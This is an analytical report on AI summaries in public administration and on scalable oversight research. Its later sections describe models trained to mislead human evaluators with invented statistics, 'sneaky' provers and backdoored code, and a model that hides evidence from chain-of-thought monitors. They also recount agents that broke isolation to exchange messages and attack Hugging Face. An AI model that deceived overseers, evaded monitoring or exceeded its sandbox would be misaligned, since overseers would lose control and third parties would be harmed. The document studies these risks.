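Wording can change a decision even when the facts stay the same. In their 1981 paper *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, while the other offered a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. In the first group, 72 per cent chose the certain option. A second group was told that 400 people would die under that same option,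 and only 22 per cent chose it.

Language models change the framing of what they summarise often enough to matter. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa et al., 2025) found that models altered the sentiment of a text in about a quarter of cases. In its experiment, people were 32 per cent more likely to say they would buy a product after reading a model's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. Shoppers have less at stake than caseworkers and no duty to read the original, so the effect on officials could be smaller. Human advisers also frame things, often deliberately, but a minister can learn that one adviser is an optimist and allow for it.

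### Where AI summaries match human ones

In 2024 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, which regulates companies and financial markets, published the results of an early trial in which its staff and Llama 2, a model from 2023, summarised submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Reviewers who did not know that AI had written some of the summaries gave the human ones 81 per cent of the available marks and the model's 47 per cent. The model's summaries often missed nuance and context. The trial used only five submissions and a model that was already dated, so it is weak evidence about current systems.

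Doctors have since preferred AI summaries in some tests. In *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (Van Veen et al., 2024), ten physicians compared AI and expert summaries of clinical documents, such as radiology reports and patients' questions. The physicians rated the best model's summaries as equal to the medical experts' in 45 per cent of cases, better in 36 per cent and worse in 19 per cent.

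A later study, *Physician- and Large Language Model–Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams and colleagues, 2025), is closer to an official's situation because its summaries condense long files. Twenty-two physicians reviewed summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing whether a doctor or a model had written them. They rated the two kinds about equally and had no clear preference. The models' summaries were more concise and coherent, but they were less comprehensive and averaged 2.9 errors, compared with 1.8 in the doctors'.

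So readers can like two summaries equally even when one leaves out more. These reviewers had the patient's record and were looking for faults. Someone with only the summary would have noticed that it was clear and short, and clarity tends to make people more confident in what they read.

The medical results are still evidence against the claim that AI summaries are always worse than human ones. A ministry should compare a tool with the summaries its staff would write when busy, but the Home Office's evaluation did not include any human-written summaries. Models may do better in medicine, however, because discharge summaries have a familiar structure, with a diagnosis, a treatment and a list of drugs. Asylum interviews are less predictable, and public consultations may be even less so.

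### What nobody thought to ask about

In a 2024 essay for *Boston Review*, Berliner argued that automated analysis is worst at picking up what is new and specific in public comments, which is what he values most in them. An official can use a system that sorts comments into categories, such as the British government's Consult tool, to count how many people oppose a new road. But one resident may point out that the proposed route floods every spring. If the system files her comment under "environmental concerns" with 400 others, the official will learn that people are worried about the environment but may approve the route without knowing that it floods.

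Berliner's argument is strongest against software that counts words or sorts comments into preset categories. A current language model can read each comment separately and list any factual claim that no other comment makes. That list would include the flooding, along with many claims that are mistaken or irrelevant. To pick out the useful one, the system would need information about what the planners had already taken into account. Giving it the planning file would help, but it would still lack anything the planners knew and never wrote down.

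Models have also had trouble finding a fact when the question uses different words from the text. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) hid a sentence in a long text and asked about it indirectly. For instance, the sentence might be that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question would be which character has been to Dresden. GPT-4o answered 99.3 per cent of such questions correctly with short texts but only 69.7 per cent with texts of about 32,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. A 50-page interview could be almost that long. Most of the other models in the test lost more than half their accuracy.

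This was a test of answering questions, which is easier in one way than summarising because the question indicates what to look for. A system that summarises an interview or a consultation has to pick out the important fact without that help. Models have become better at handling long texts since then, and a department can also split a file into shorter parts. But splitting can hide the connection between passages, such as a date on page 4 that explains a remark on page 41.

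People reading thousands of comments miss things too. A tired clerk may file the comment about flooding under "environment" as readily as software would. But an official at a public meeting can ask the resident how deep the water gets. Berliner's argument is therefore a stronger reason to keep some direct contact with the public than to have clerks do all the sorting instead of models.

Minority opinions face a similar risk, and the 18 models tested as summarisers under-represented them. A different procedure, described in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (Tessler and colleagues, 2024), has produced better results. Researchers at Google DeepMind and their collaborators had small groups in Britain write down their opinions on political questions. A language model drafted statements for each group, the members ranked the drafts and criticised the top one, and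 the model revised it.

Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators, and the researchers' analysis of the texts found that the successful ones included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position. The groups were small, and a statement meant to win agreement differs from a neutral report to a minister. But unlike asylum claimants, the participants saw the draft and could object before anyone relied on it. With an interpreter and a copy of his summary, the man in the imagined interview would need only a few minutes to notice that it left out his brother.

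## Whether officials can and do check the summaries

The man with the imagined asylum claim could correct his summary because he knew what he had said, but officials usually have to check summaries of what strangers wrote. Between February and April 2025, a commission reviewing the water industry in England and Wales received 50,114 responses to its call for evidence. Its staff used Consult, the British government's tool for sorting responses into themes. According to the UK government press release *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts then needed 22 hours to check the results.

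The Independent Water Commission (2025) describes a smaller role for Consult, which helped staff find themes in the written answers to a questionnaire. Campaigns had organised all but 1,769 of the submissions, and the commission considered two campaigns separately because their 4,146 submissions did not fit the questionnaire. Policy experts read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and environmental groups one by one. They therefore read any unusual point a water company made, but might see the same point from a member of the public only if it became a theme.

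It is also unclear what the government counted as a response. In Consult's evaluations, a response is one person's answer to one question, but the commission counted whole submissions to a questionnaire with 73 questions.

### How Consult sorts answers

Consult groups all the answers to a question into a long list of themes, then condenses the list. Officials who know the policy read the themes alongside example answers and can merge, split, add or reword themes. A language model then files each answer under one or more of the approved themes. Officials see the totals on a dashboard, where they can also open the original answers.

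Officials influence the result most when they approve the themes, because the totals cover only the themes on the list. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool's first live test, on Scottish proposals to regulate non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The officials there split a theme called "all protected characteristics" into a separate theme for each characteristic, such as age or disability, because they knew what they would have to decide.

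Six Scottish officials checked how Consult had categorized every answer. For a much larger consultation on disability benefits, the Department for Work and Pensions had 125 people check 87,738 answers before it decided whether to use Consult on the full set. The Incubator for AI, the government team that built Consult, also ran both evaluations.

### How closely the tool agrees with people

The evaluations measure agreement between the tool and the reviewer using F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R). Precision here is the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer also chose, and recall is the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool also chose.

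F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a reviewer files an answer under both "cost" and "safety" and the tool files it only under "cost", precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.67. The evaluators averaged the F1 scores over all the answers.

| Consultation | Tool compared with a person | Two people compared |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures, Scotland | 0.76 | 0.81, from an earlier consultation |
| Water industry | 0.79 and 0.82, for two groups of reviewers | 0.74 |
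| Disability benefits | 0.816 | 0.710 |

On the benefits consultation, reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73 per cent of answers, while two people assigned identical themes to the same answer only 65 per cent of the time. The government concludes from such figures that Consult is at least as accurate as humans. The figures are weaker evidence than they look, because reviewers in the Scottish and benefits tests saw and edited Consult's themes instead of assigning their own from scratch.

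Suppose two reviewers each change a quarter of the tool's answers, choosing which ones independently and never making the same change. Each agrees with the tool 75 per cent of the time, but they agree with each other only about 56 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75). The tool would look more reliable than the reviewers even if every change corrected a real mistake and each reviewer had missed the mistakes the other corrected.

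The benefits evaluation also compared scores from two different rounds. The score for two people came from an early round and the tool's score from a later one, after policy experts had given more feedback on the themes. These scores cannot support a comparison, because the tool's score can nearly double between rounds. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports such a change in a test of Consult on answers from an organised campaign, to questions such as what losing a disability payment would mean for someone's life. In the early round the tool scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against two reviewers, who scored about 0.48 against each other. In the later round it scored 0.86 against a single reviewer.

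The water figures include a more obvious mismatch. The government says that Consult agreed with "one or both" groups of experts almost 83 per cent of the time, whereas the groups agreed with each other only 55 per cent of the time. But the tool could match either group, while each group could match only the other. If agreeing means choosing exactly the same themes, the tool matched both groups in at most 55 per cent of cases, so its average agreement with a single group was between about 42 and 69 per cent. On F1 scores, which are a fairer comparison, the tool still does better, but by much less.

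Better evidence comes from a similar tool that the Department for Transport built with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) tested the tool on answers to 11 questions that people had already coded without seeing its work, and it scored 0.75. Where the evaluators could also compare people with one another, the tool generally agreed with people at least about as well as people agreed among themselves. Such tools therefore seem to sort answers into common themes roughly as well as people do.

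Consult can do well on average and still make a mistake that a minister would care about. On one of the Scottish questions, its most common theme appeared in 318 answers and the next in 277. After the reviewers' corrections, the figures were 250 and 329, so the two themes swapped places. Makinson and colleagues treat this as a small difference because no theme on that question moved more than one place. The swap matters little if both themes lead to the same policy, but a minister who asked for the public's main reason would have got the wrong one.

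### What 22 hours of checking can show

The government has not said how the experts spent their 22 hours on the water responses. As an illustration, if each check took two minutes, they could have covered 660 responses, or about 1.3 per cent of 50,000.

If those 660 were a random sample and contained no errors, the true error rate would probably be below about 0.45 per cent, which still allows for some 227 misfiled responses among the 50,000. This estimate uses the statistical rule of three. When n random checks find no errors, the true rate is probably below 3/n, because a higher rate would have produced at least one error in the sample 95 per cent of the time.

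In a real sample, reviewers would change some of the tool's answers. If they changed 27 per cent, as they did for the benefits consultation, they would change about 178 of the 660, which would put the rate for the whole set between about 24 and 30 per cent. A modest sample can therefore measure a common kind of disagreement quite accurately. It can also show whether a tool has started to do worse. The benefits team began its work before the consultation closed, so it checked another 3,400 answers afterwards and again left 73 per cent unchanged.

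If only five of the 50,000 people made a particular point, a sample of 660 has about a 6 per cent chance of including any of them. Officials may take less than two minutes per response, since the median check in Scotland took 23 seconds. At that pace they could read about 3,400 responses in 22 hours and would have roughly a 30 per cent chance of reading at least one of the five. To raise the chance to 95 per cent, they would have to read about 45 per cent of the responses, which would take some 750 hours at two minutes each.

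A reviewer who reads one of the five also has to notice that its point is new and that no theme covers it, while working through many answers that mostly repeat one another.

### Points that only a few people make

In the Scottish test, both Consult and the reviewers could label an answer "Other" if it gave a reason that no theme covered. The reviewers used the label 793 times and Consult used it 47 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed the label "No Reason Given", so Consult had missed the reason in those answers.

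Reviewers told Makinson and colleagues that they had marked some of the 793 answers "Other" because the replies were generally negative, and sometimes because they had overlooked an existing theme. When they went back to these answers, they often found that Consult's original long list had covered the point. Some of the gaps therefore arose when officials helped shorten and edit the list.

In the benefits consultation, Consult could not flag a missing theme, because only the reviewers had the option "None of the above". They used it for 4.5 per cent of answers. The Incubator for AI reasonably takes this as reassurance that the list left out no common theme, but 4.5 per cent of the 70,738 answers in that round is nearly 3,200, and any of them could contain something the department did not know. When the team compared the tool's ranking of themes with the reviewers', it also left out every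 theme that appeared in fewer than 5 per cent of answers. On a question with 5,000 answers, that could exclude a point made by 249 people.

The team had a sensible reason for the cut-off, since tiny changes in a small theme can move it several places in the ranking. The team also tested whether the tool treated disabled people's answers worse than other people's and found almost no difference, with F1 scores of 0.819 and 0.815. Such tests can rule out a large bias against a big group but not the loss of a few unusual answers.

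Besides the main themes, the Department for Transport's tool looks for "golden insights", points that only a few people may have raised but that could matter for policy. In live use, reviewers kept most of the tool's insights unchanged, and the department reports that the tool had found 90 per cent of those on the final list. But the reviewers worked from the tool's list and a random sample of answers, so nobody counted a point as missing if it appeared in neither. On two of the consultations the tool scored 100 per cent, which means only that the reviewers had no insights to add.

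The department's blind test is more informative about omissions. People wrote 165 themes for the 11 questions without seeing the tool's list, and the tool found 124 of them. It found between 57 per cent of them on the worst question and 85 per cent on the best. About half of the tool's themes matched nothing on the human lists. Some may have been points that people missed, and others may have been trivial or invented, but the evaluators did not separate them.

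### Better ways to look for what is missing

The easiest way to help officials check a summary is to link each claim to its source, and Consult's dashboard already lets them open the answers behind a theme. Scottish reviewers first saw three example answers for each theme, asked for more and got ten. Links let an official check the claims in a summary but don't show what is missing from it.

To find omissions, an official has to start from the answers rather than the summary. A good place to start is the answers that the tool filed under no theme or under "No Reason Given". In Scotland these would have included many of the points the tool had failed to recognise. She can also search the answers for subjects she expects to see, or ask people who know the area what they would expect. A transport planner who finds no mention of flooding in replies about a riverside road has reason to look further.

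Reading a random sample of answers before seeing the tool's themes helps officials find fairly common points. If 3 per cent of people raise a point, a random sample of 99 answers has a 95 per cent chance of including it. The Department for Transport gives its staff a similar calculation and found that reviewing 100 answers took between one and five hours, so this check is practical. To have the same chance of finding a point that only five of 50,000 people made, an official would need to read nearly half the answers.

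Planted test cases can measure how well a tool finds rare points. Staff could invent 20 answers, each containing a point nobody else has made, mix them with the real ones and count how many of the 20 points appear in the tool's list. If 18 appear, the best estimate is that the tool finds 90 per cent of points like these, although with so few tests the true figure could be from about 68 to 99 per cent. Staff would have to remove the invented answers before anyone counted opinions. The test also covers only the kinds of rare point that staff can imagine.

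Jeni Tennison, who chairs a panel that advises the British government on responsible AI, writes in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2026) that language models are hardest to test where public bodies have no collection of queries "being answered well and correctly". Departments could build such a collection by keeping old consultations that people had coded carefully without help from a tool.

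Comparing the output of two systems can help to estimate how many points both have missed. Ecologists use the same method to count the fish in a lake. Suppose one system lists 80 distinct points from a set of answers and another lists 60, with 48 on both lists. The second system has found 48 of the first one's 80 points, or 60 per cent. If its 60 points are also 60 per cent of all the points in the answers, there are 100 in total. The two lists together contain 92, so both systems have missed about eight.

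The estimate assumes that the two systems miss points independently. If both miss another 20 points, perhaps because people expressed them in a dialect that neither handles well, the calculation still gives 100, and the official will believe she is missing eight points when she is missing 28. The transport tool runs its models several times and files an answer under a theme only if most runs agree. This improved its scores, but the department used only Google's Gemini models, which probably share some blind spots. A person who reads some of the answers without AI is a better second system.

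Respondents could also check the summaries if a department sent each of them the themes under which it had filed their reply and asked whether anything was missing. Politicians already get a similar check. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Italian Senate uses AI to group similar amendments. A senator who finds her amendment in the wrong group has good reason to complain, but a member of the public who sees only national totals cannot tell how the department filed their answer.

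### Whether officials look

The Scottish and benefits reviewers changed what the tool gave them. In Scotland they added 1,671 themes to answers and removed 763. On the benefits consultation they added 19,047 and removed 6,498. In both tests they added more than twice as many themes as they removed, so when they disagreed with the tool, they mostly thought it had left something out. They also spent more time on longer answers.

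These people knew that checking was their task, and in Scotland they checked every answer. They may still have kept some of the tool's answers that they would not have chosen on their own. Psychologists call this tendency to stay close to a supplied starting point anchoring. The transport department's tool scored 0.75 against people who had worked without seeing its answers and 0.93 against people who had edited them. Anchoring could explain part of the gap, but the two tests used different consultations. A department could test for anchoring by giving the same consultation responses to two groups of staff and showing the tool's themes to only one group.

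Reviewers of the campaign answers in the benefits test saw the tool's themes and still changed so much that its score fell below 0.5, which is evidence against strong anchoring. Still, people may find it much harder to notice errors in a nearly right answer than to reject a plainly poor one.

Experiments on algorithmic advice also give little support to the idea that officials trust machines blindly. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which people received the same advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. None of the three groups, made up of 605 people, 904 people and 1,345 civil servants, followed the algorithm more readily than the expert. In the second experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from the algorithm or the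 expert, but the civil servants in the third experiment were not. The civil servants took part soon after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefit cases, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made them more alert.

In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) report an experiment in which Dutch police officers followed an AI system's recommendations when these matched their own professional judgement. Explanations from the system did not increase the officers' trust. Officers who behave this way will reject some bad advice, but also good advice that would have corrected their own mistakes.

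Both studies tested advice about a case on which the official could form her own opinion. An official who reads only a consultation summary has no such opinion to compare it with. The Dutch study also compared how civil servants treated advice from experts and from algorithms. An official who accepted everything from both would show no special deference to algorithms, but would also catch no errors. The experiments are therefore good evidence against special deference to algorithms, but they do not show that officials would notice a theme missing from a summary.

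Checking also takes effort, and people want to do less of it as a tool improves. Judging by the model of the flood official, this is often reasonable. The Scottish officials found approving the themes mentally demanding, and it did not get easier with practice. They worried that the list had to be perfect because they could not change it later. Afterwards they thought they should have trusted the tool's first list more. One said "it would be great not to have to do 100% checking", but the group still wanted some human checks.

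In its announcement of the Scottish results, the UK government promised that officials will continue to review the themes and the sorting through the dashboard. The promise does not specify how many answers they will read. At the Scottish median of 23 seconds per answer, checking all the answers to a single question from 100,000 people would take about 640 hours. The Department for Transport already makes a formal check of the sorting optional, and wants its staff to spend their time on the list of themes and on reading answers for the final report. This is a sensible choice if staff do read the answers, given how well the tools sort common themes.

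Officials are less likely to check the summaries when they face a deadline. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), a post from the British housing ministry about trials of a similar tool, PlanAI, reports that councils found it particularly useful for handling large volumes of replies "within tight deadlines". They also found that it worked best with professional oversight and clear procedures. But the deadlines that lead councils to use the tool also limit how long their planners can spend checking the results. None of the published trials compared checking under a deadline with checking without one. A department could do this by deliberately misfiling a few answers and comparing how many its staff corrected in a busy week and in a quiet one.

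Demand for Consult already exceeds what its team can supply, and the UK government's *Consult* (2026) announces a waiting list ahead of a full rollout planned for 2027. The government hopes eventually to save 75,000 working days a year across about 600 consultations, an average of 125 days each. If departments spent a tenth of the time saved on checking for what the tool had missed, an average consultation would get about 12 days of checking, roughly four times what the experts spent on the water responses.

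## Whether people can check systems more capable than themselves

An official who opens 100 consultation answers can understand each one, but reading individual records is not enough to check a system's finding that rests on a pattern across millions of them, or on reasoning she cannot follow. Suppose a tax office's system compares five million returns and lists 1,000 firms as probable frauds. The official opens one firm's file and sees invoices that look ordinary on their own and suspicious only next to thousands of others. She cannot tell from the file whether the system is right.

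She can judge the list by its results. If inspectors visit 100 of the firms at random and find fraud at 80, the list is mostly right, whatever the reason. But many findings can't be tested this way. If a system reports that unemployment in the north fell mainly because of a training scheme rather than a new factory, nobody can observe what unemployment would have been without the scheme. The official has to judge the system's argument, and two experiments from 2024 found that common ways of training a model can make its arguments harder to judge.

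### Correct answers that people cannot follow

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, gave a language model school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was sound made nearly twice as many errors with the heavily trained model's solutions as with those of less trained models, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

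The researchers next tried to train for checkability, which they define as completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the model solves the problems correctly and the checker accepts its solutions. Soundness means that the checker rejects every wrong solution, even one written to deceive. A strong model, the "prover", earned rewards in its "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced a much smaller model, the "verifier", and in its "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that convinced it. After each round, the verifier trained on the latest sneaky solutions, so tricks that had fooled it before stopped working.

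In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. An early sneaky solution contained an error anyone can spot, giving five times nine as 36. A later one used five times Aliya's age instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75, but all its arithmetic was correct.

By the end, people could check the helpful solutions as well as they had checked the original model's, and the model had gained about half as much accuracy as it would have from training for correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at 60 per cent with training for checkable solutions and 80 per cent with training for correct answers alone. At those rates, a ministry that insisted on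 solutions its staff could check would get twice as many wrong answers, though it would have a better chance of catching them.

The method's success also depended on how much less computing power the verifier had than the prover. It worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check the prover's work, but they don't rule out that badly chosen settings caused the failure.

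Kim and Lee tried to make a model's answers easier to check without making them less accurate. They had one model solve the problem as well as it could and a second, the "translator", rewrite the solution in a form that a weaker model could check. The translated answers were correct 56.9 per cent of the time, compared with 57.0 per cent for the solver alone and 22.3 per cent for their own version of the earlier method. The researchers used small, old models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

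A translation also doesn't have to follow the steps the solver took to reach its answer. An official who only wants to know whether the answer is right can still check the translated proof, because its soundness doesn't depend on who found it. But a claimant who is owed the actual reasons for a refusal may not get them from the translation.

### Answers that win approval

Developers also train models on human approval. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and training pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this training made answers better or only more convincing.

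In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a computer program, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run their own tests.

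Asking people to rate every answer during training would have cost too much, so the researchers trained on substitutes for human ratings and then had people judge the results. For the reading task, they used ratings predicted from either users' comparisons of chatbots on a public website or people's earlier judgments of this kind of argument. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot had mostly written a few simple tests.

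| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general ratings | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, ratings for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

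The models' answers were barely more correct after training than before. In the second row, evaluators choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. The evaluators did make an effort. They used the full three minutes on the reading task, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests.

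The trained models became better at defending mistakes. They invented statistics that looked authoritative and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were also harder to read. These programs passed every test the evaluators wrote, while the untrained model's faulty programs usually failed the first one. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on whether its answers were correct, it improved at the task and misled people far less often.

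These were small models by today's standards, and an expert with a day to check their output might not be misled by them. But officials often have only minutes or seconds. A department could also repeat the experiment accidentally. If a supplier trained a summary tool on caseworkers' ratings, the tool would learn to produce what caseworkers like to read. Caseworkers can't lower a summary's rating for leaving out a fact if they don't know it was left out.

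### Help for a weaker judge

Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that let people supervise systems more knowledgeable or capable than themselves. The simplest idea is to split a hard evaluation into simpler ones, have people supervise those, and recombine the results. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes proposals of this kind.

Suppose a system reports that new bus timetables caused patients in 40 towns to miss hospital appointments. A health ministry's staff can look up when the timetables changed, count the missed appointments before and after, and see whether similar towns without a change had the same rise. They can do this even if they could not have found the pattern themselves. But they cannot check a fraud score in this way if it adds up thousands of weak signals, because no signal means anything alone. Small checking errors also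 add up. If staff judge each of 50 steps correctly 99 per cent of the time, they will judge all 50 correctly only about 60 per cent of the time.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field, finds that the evidence for checking a model's reasoning step by step comes mainly from mathematics and code, where steps more often have answers that someone can verify than they do in open-ended work.

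Another method uses one model to criticise another. Such criticism has helped people find flaws in summaries and code, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), although the critics also report flaws that do not exist. Criticism is particularly useful for finding omissions. If a second system tells a caseworker that her summary leaves out a threat to the claimant's brother, mentioned on page 31 of the interview, she can turn to that page instead of searching the whole interview. A false report takes her only a minute to rule out. But nobody could check an objection about a pattern across five million tax returns by turning to a single page.

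In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a person who knows less than either of them decides. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* calls the evidence for debate mainly theoretical, and Kirchner and colleagues note that in an earlier experiment, debates between humans did not help judges who had little time. More recent results are better. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested people on ten scientific and technological discoveries that take expertise to understand. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 per cent before the debate to 57.6 per cent after it, and chance alone would produce a difference this large about three times in 100. They were still wrong more than four times in ten, although their most confident judgements were more reliable. Accuracy on related topics rose less, and that rise could easily have been due to chance.

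When the judges were weaker language models, debate brought no comparable gain in most settings and sometimes made them less accurate. This is a reason to keep people as judges, and it suggests that the best format depends on who is judging. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a format in which models work through their disagreements together instead of competing. The weakest AI judge did 6.3 per cent better with this format than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7 and 2.8 per cent worse. The comparison used only one pair of models as advisers.

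Most officials get one system's answer, and perhaps a chance to question it, rather than a debate between two systems. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges in several experiments did worse with a single adviser than with two opponents, and that many human judges went wrong because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In those experiments, however, the adviser was assigned the wrong answer half the time. A system that is usually right would mislead people less often, so the experiments probably overstate how much a minister would gain from a second system. The second system would help her most on the questions where the first is weakest, but she may not know which questions those are.

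### What happens as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight fails as the system under supervision pulls ahead. They had language models play games in which an overseer, the "Guard", tries to see through an opponent, "Houdini". Each model received an Elo rating for each role, on the scale that chess players use. If the Guard's rating is G and Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is

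p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

The chance is 50 per cent when the ratings are equal, 24 per cent when Houdini leads by 200 points, 9 per cent at 400 points, and about 1 per cent at 800.

These ratings measure skill at one game, and general ability does not improve every skill equally, so the kind of check matters as well as the size of the gap in general ability. In the debate game, where the Guard was the judge, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at fooling them. In a game where the Guard had to find a fault that Houdini had planted in a program, general ability helped Houdini more than the Guard.

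Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed if the model being overseen led its overseer by 400 points in general ability. The estimates allow for a chain of overseers, in which each model supervises a slightly stronger one and every link has to hold. Oversight succeeded 51.7 per cent of the time in debate, 13.5 per cent in the party game Mafia, 10.0 per cent in finding a planted fault and 9.4 per cent in a role-played escape, and these rates generally fell further as the gap widened. A judge who picks a side at random in a debate is right half the time, so 51.7 per cent means that oversight had almost stopped working, although *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes debate as having the highest success rate.

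The games are simplified, the researchers told the models to deceive, and no person played the Guard. The percentages therefore don't show how often a system trying to help a minister would mislead her. The direction of the results is more informative. Her ability to judge an argument changes little from year to year while the systems improve, so a check that relies on it will probably weaken. An inspector's visit to a suspect firm does not weaken in the same way, because a more persuasive report cannot change what the inspector finds.

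### Reading the model itself

If an official cannot judge a system's argument, a specialist might look inside the model instead. Interpretability research studies what the numbers inside a model represent and how they produce its answers. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one. The answer was correct, but nobody could have known from the text that the explanation was wrong. The researchers said their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

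Simpler tools look for a warning sign without explaining the whole calculation. Wen and colleagues tested a "probe", a small program that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether its output is faulty. Earlier researchers had trained a model to write flawed code when a certain trigger appeared, and a probe of this kind detected the flawed code with a score of 99.3, where 50 is guesswork and 100 is perfect. On models that had learned from approval training to mislead people, it did little better than guessing. A department that plants errors to test its checks has the same problem, because a tool may catch every planted error and miss those that ordinary training produces. Caputo hopes interpretability will let courts review the substance of an agency's decisions, but that would require tools that work on the particular decision in dispute.

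Evidence is easier to get from the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a problem. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a system card that defines the "monitorability" of this text as how far it "contains incriminating information about the model's misbehavior". In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers co-signed a paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

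OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and acknowledged that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better able to control what it writes there. Forkast reports control scores of 60.9 per cent for Astra and 16.1 per cent for Sol. A chain of thought reveals less about how a model reached its answer when the model can more easily shape the text.

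OpenAI says its concerns about evasion rest largely on tests in which it told the model to avoid detection, and that it has seen no sign of hidden messages in the chain of thought. It also considers Astra better behaved than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. That is encouraging, but if the flags depended partly on the chain of thought, some of the drop could be because Astra left less evidence there. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

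Astra reportedly uses a "looped" architecture, which passes information through the same layers several times before the model writes the next word, so it can do more of its reasoning without producing any text. Fortune (2026) reports that several AI safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until people could not follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard.

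None of this makes Astra's findings less accurate, because monitorability concerns evidence of misbehaviour. A ministry could still test Astra's list of suspect firms by visiting them. The loss of monitorability matters for findings that nobody can check against results, where an official may have only the written reasoning to rely on.

### Three people and 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to work in isolation on a hacking test found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Afterwards, OpenAI invited METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, to work out what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the investigation in unusual detail.

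Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and wrote while reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If each had only a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, to read them all.

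The reviewers therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed further agents. The agents looked for patterns and picked out short excerpts for the three reviewers to read. They used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied for free, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The reviewers tried to spot-check the analysis, but the excerpts made little sense without their context and the analysis often failed to highlight the most important findings, so they had to defer to it "to a substantial extent".

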